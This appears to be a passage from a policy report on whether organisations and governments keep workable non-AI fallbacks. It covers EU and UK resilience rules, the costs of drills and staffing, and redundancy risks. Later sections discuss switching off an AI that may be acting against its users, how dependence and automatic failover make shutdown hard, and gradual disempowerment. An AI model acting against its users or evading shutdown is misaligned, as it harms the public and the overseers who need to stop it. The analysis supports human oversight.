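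The European Union has similar requirements in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year and have an exit strategy for the technology suppliers behind those functions. European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain's Treasury can also designate critical suppliers, and Shelby reported in July 2026 that commentators expected the designations to include major AI and cloud companies.

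The EU's AI Act applies to many more sectors but requires less continuity. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. Developers must design these systems so that a person can override or stop them, and organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust. An ambulance service could therefore comply without having a working fallback.

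Most of these high-risk duties were scheduled to start in August 2026. Shelby describes a provisional agreement, reached in May 2026, to delay them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote.

The main official document on using AI in industrial control systems, which run power stations, waterworks and factories, is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published it in December 2025. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also advises owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to plan for AI failures. Owners have no legal duty to follow this advice unless another rule requires the same thing.

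### How a firm can follow the rules on AI and have no fallback

Shelby treats trustworthiness and resilience as separate properties, and firms usually assign them to different people. A model-risk team or AI committee checks accuracy and fairness, while an operational resilience team plans for outages. These groups rarely share a register of the systems they oversee.

One of Shelby's examples is a firm that replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model may be accurate, fair and well documented, and staff may review the payments it flags. But if the firm has scrapped the old rules, it has no other way to monitor payments.

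Having human reviewers doesn't ensure that an organization can run without AI. Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day, the model flags 2,000 of them, and 100 reviewers check 20 each. The reviewers can overrule the model on any flagged payment, so the bank has real human oversight. If the model stops, they can still check only 2,000 payments a day, or one in 1,000, and they no longer know which ones to check. The bank must either let the rest through unchecked or hold them up.

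Keeping the old rules would help, but perhaps not enough. If they are cruder and flag 1% of payments, reviewers would face 20,000 alerts a day, ten times what they can handle. The bank would need to decide beforehand which alerts to review first, such as those above a certain value, and how long it could hold the rest.

Shelby proposes sorting every AI system by how critical it is and by what the firm could do without it. The firm might be able to switch to another model or drop to a reduced or manual service, or it might have no alternative. If a critical service has no alternative, Shelby says the board should know and engineers should try to create one. The firm should also rehearse any manual process it has. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has shut down the manual process or let it deteriorate, and would count the system as having no alternative even if the register lists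 one.

A firm should also assess its total reliance on each supplier, because a model used for several minor tasks may be critical overall. An impact tolerance should cover wrong answers as well as downtime, so that the firm decides in advance how bad its results can get before it switches to the fallback. This is hard when an outside supplier can change the model without notice, as Shelby acknowledges.

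The examples are simplified, and Shelby doesn't count how many firms have fictional fallbacks. Shelby cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, but only a small fraction of uses were fully autonomous. Many firms therefore probably still had people who could do the work, and the framework would be most useful before those people leave.

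### What it would cost to keep a fallback working

Running a service with its AI turned off is the most direct test of whether a fallback works. A dispatch room could hold a monthly drill in which staff handle real calls by hand while the AI keeps running in the background, ready to take over. If each drill needs ten extra people for eight hours at $60 an hour, the drills would cost about $58,000 a year, or about 1% of the $6 million annual cost of the fallback in the earlier worked example. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients already have to run two emergency exercises a year, and they could use one to practise working without AI.

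Drills can give false confidence because managers tend to schedule them for quiet periods. London's ambulance service coped well with pen and paper during overnight maintenance, but not on New Year's Eve. Ten successful drills in a row still don't rule out, at 95% confidence, a fallback that fails a quarter of the time. Drills can also cause outages, and Goldstein lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of the November ones.

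A longer test can reveal a shortage of people that a short one would miss. Suppose a room needs 20 people on each 12-hour shift when staff work by hand. That makes 120 places to fill over 72 hours, and someone who rests for 12 hours between shifts can fill three of them. The service therefore needs 40 people who can work without the AI. If it has only 25, it has enough to pass a one-shift drill, but over three days it can fill only 75 of the 120 places.

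The 72-hour period is somewhat arbitrary. It would have covered both November outages, but some failures last much longer. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's health service took about four months to restore its computer systems. Dispatch rooms also need to know what happens in the first few minutes, which a three-day average could hide.

An organisation can set a target for how soon after losing the AI its staff must have the service running safely by hand. A chemical plant might choose 30 minutes if automatic safety devices can hold the process in the meantime. A dispatch room would need a much shorter target. Suppose it receives 100 calls an hour, takes 15 minutes to switch over, and can then handle 110 an hour. By the end of the switch, 25 callers are waiting, and because staff can handle only ten more calls an hour than come in, the queue takes another two and a half hours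 to clear.

Regulators could also require a minimum number of people on each shift who can work without AI. It takes about five employees to keep one position staffed around the clock, so a minimum of eight such dispatchers per shift would require about 40 employees. At $90,000 each, they would cost $3.6 million a year, although they could do other useful work while the AI is running.

If the requirement were only a headcount, a service could meet it with staff who had forgotten how to dispatch by hand. American nuclear plants are a better model, because they must have a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, and the operators must pass an operating test every year.

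If a service can be interrupted for a few hours, the organisation running it could pay people to stay available instead of employing them full-time. For example, it could pay 40 former claims handlers $12,000 a year each, or $480,000 in total, to work one practice day a month and come in during an emergency. A government could fund a reserve like this where much of the benefit goes to the public. However, several organisations may rely on the same people, and a shared failure would mean they all needed them at once.

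Standby payments also need penalties, or people may take the money without being ready. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available and penalises them if they fail to perform. After Winter Storm Elliott it imposed penalties of about $1.8 billion, which a settlement later cut by roughly a third. An organisation paying for human standby could test it with unannounced calls and withhold payment from anyone who did not appear or could no longer do the work.

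### Can backup make failures more likely?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backup can make a system less safe. He considered proposals to station more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the extra guards might help an attacker. Guards might also be less alert because each expected the others to notice an intruder, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

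The same could happen with AI. A manual override gives attackers another way into a system. Staff may check an AI's decisions less carefully if they think a second model is checking them too. Managers might also adopt a new version sooner because they trust their fallback to catch any problems. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, some managers had counted on a second rubber seal in each booster joint to work if the first failed, but the cold on the morning of the launch impaired both seals.

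Sagan's argument is a reason to make backup independent and to give particular people clear responsibility for it. He did not conclude that backup is useless. The earlier worked example also suggests that only severe complacency would outweigh the benefit of a good fallback. The fallback there cut the harm from each failure by 90%, so complacency would have to make failures ten times as common to cancel the benefit.

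A poor fallback is more dangerous than a good one because a smaller rise in failures cancels its benefit. If it reduces the harm from each failure only from $20 million to $16 million, a 25% rise in failures is enough, even before counting the cost of the fallback. A fallback that exists only on paper prevents no harm, so any extra risk that managers take because of it makes things worse. Honest drills have some value even when they go badly, because managers who have watched a fallback fail are less likely to rely on it.

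### When a society may need to switch AI off

A government might need a fallback even when AI is working, because it might want to stop a system after discovering a dangerous flaw or suspecting that the system is acting against its users' interests. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a computer is often a practical safeguard. This safeguard becomes harder to use when essential services depend on the system. An organisation may then have the legal right and physical access to stop the system, but no workable alternative to it.

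Dependence on an AI system can make the legal authority to shut it down hard to use. Suppose a government suspects that an AI system in the country's hospitals has a fault that would do $100 billion of harm if left alone. Shutting the system down for a month would prevent that harm. If the hospitals can work without AI, the shutdown costs $2 billion, so the government should act if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance the fault is real. If they cannot, the shutdown costs $40 billion, and the government should wait until the chance is above 40%. The law is the same in both cases, but in the second the government needs far stronger evidence, and the fault may do its damage while officials collect that evidence.

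Governments faced a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis, when they rescued large banks because letting them collapse would have hurt too many other people. A supplier also has less reason to fear a regulator's other demands if it knows the regulator can't shut it down without doing too much harm.

A fallback lets a government act on warnings about an AI system, some of which will turn out to be false. The ordinary break-even calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only how often the system fails. A country could therefore have good reason to keep the ability to run its hospitals without AI even if the AI never broke down.

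A second AI system won't always help, and it may do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can keep a service going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a hazardous process make it harder to stop. If a hospital's software automatically switches to another copy when the first goes offline, an official can't stop it by turning off the first. Stopping the system also can't undo decisions that people or other machines have already acted on.

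Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raise a broader worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition will push organisations to use it, and people will lose much of the influence that came from being needed. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and people might keep the right to vote or own companies while those rights gave them less and less control.

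On this view, a society that can no longer run its services without AI has lost bargaining power as well as a safety measure. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI has replaced people almost everywhere, and they do not estimate how likely it is. Keeping a few manual dispatch rooms would do little to prevent it. A government that can still provide food, power and health care without AI could at least reverse some decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise judge control more by whether people can take work back from AI in practice than by whether they have a formal right to do so.

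A halt in the development of new AI models would not require any of this fallback capacity. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 would have kept working during that pause. A long halt could be inconvenient if it also prevented developers from repairing old models, but no hospital or bank would have to return to manual work on the day it began.

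A pause in AI development would leave existing models in use, so society's dependence on AI is mainly an argument against withdrawing those models. The fallback needed after a withdrawal depends on how many models go. If one new version is faulty, its developer may be able to restore the previous one. If all of a company's models are withdrawn, customers can try a rival's. If a government withdraws every model that could do the job, a service needs people or older software to do it.

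### Will slow adoption give institutions time?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a less alarming picture in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, hospitals and emergency services will hand over their most difficult work gradually and have time to notice problems and adjust.

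The controllers who landed planes in November fit that account, as do the British and European rules, which were in force before most banks had given AI much independent authority. Because adoption is slow, today's institutions also still employ many people who know how to work without AI, and preserving their skills now is easier than rebuilding them later would be.

But slow change can also make a loss harder to notice. Through staff turnover, a dispatch room can lose most of its manual experience over several years while staying fully staffed. Institutions benefit from a slow transition only if they use the time to prepare, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that they will. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Their position on fallback capacity is therefore closer to that of people who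 worry about its dismantling than the two sides' disagreement over the speed of change might suggest.

The response to the grounding of American flights supports both sides of the argument about whether institutions learn from failures. On the day of the outage, Duffy raised his request for new air traffic equipment from $30 billion to $50 billion. The money would go toward making failures rarer, and a new network could include the independent backup that the FAA lacked. But Daniels told Hurt that the earlier request had included no extra money for controllers, and that he did not yet know whether the new one would.
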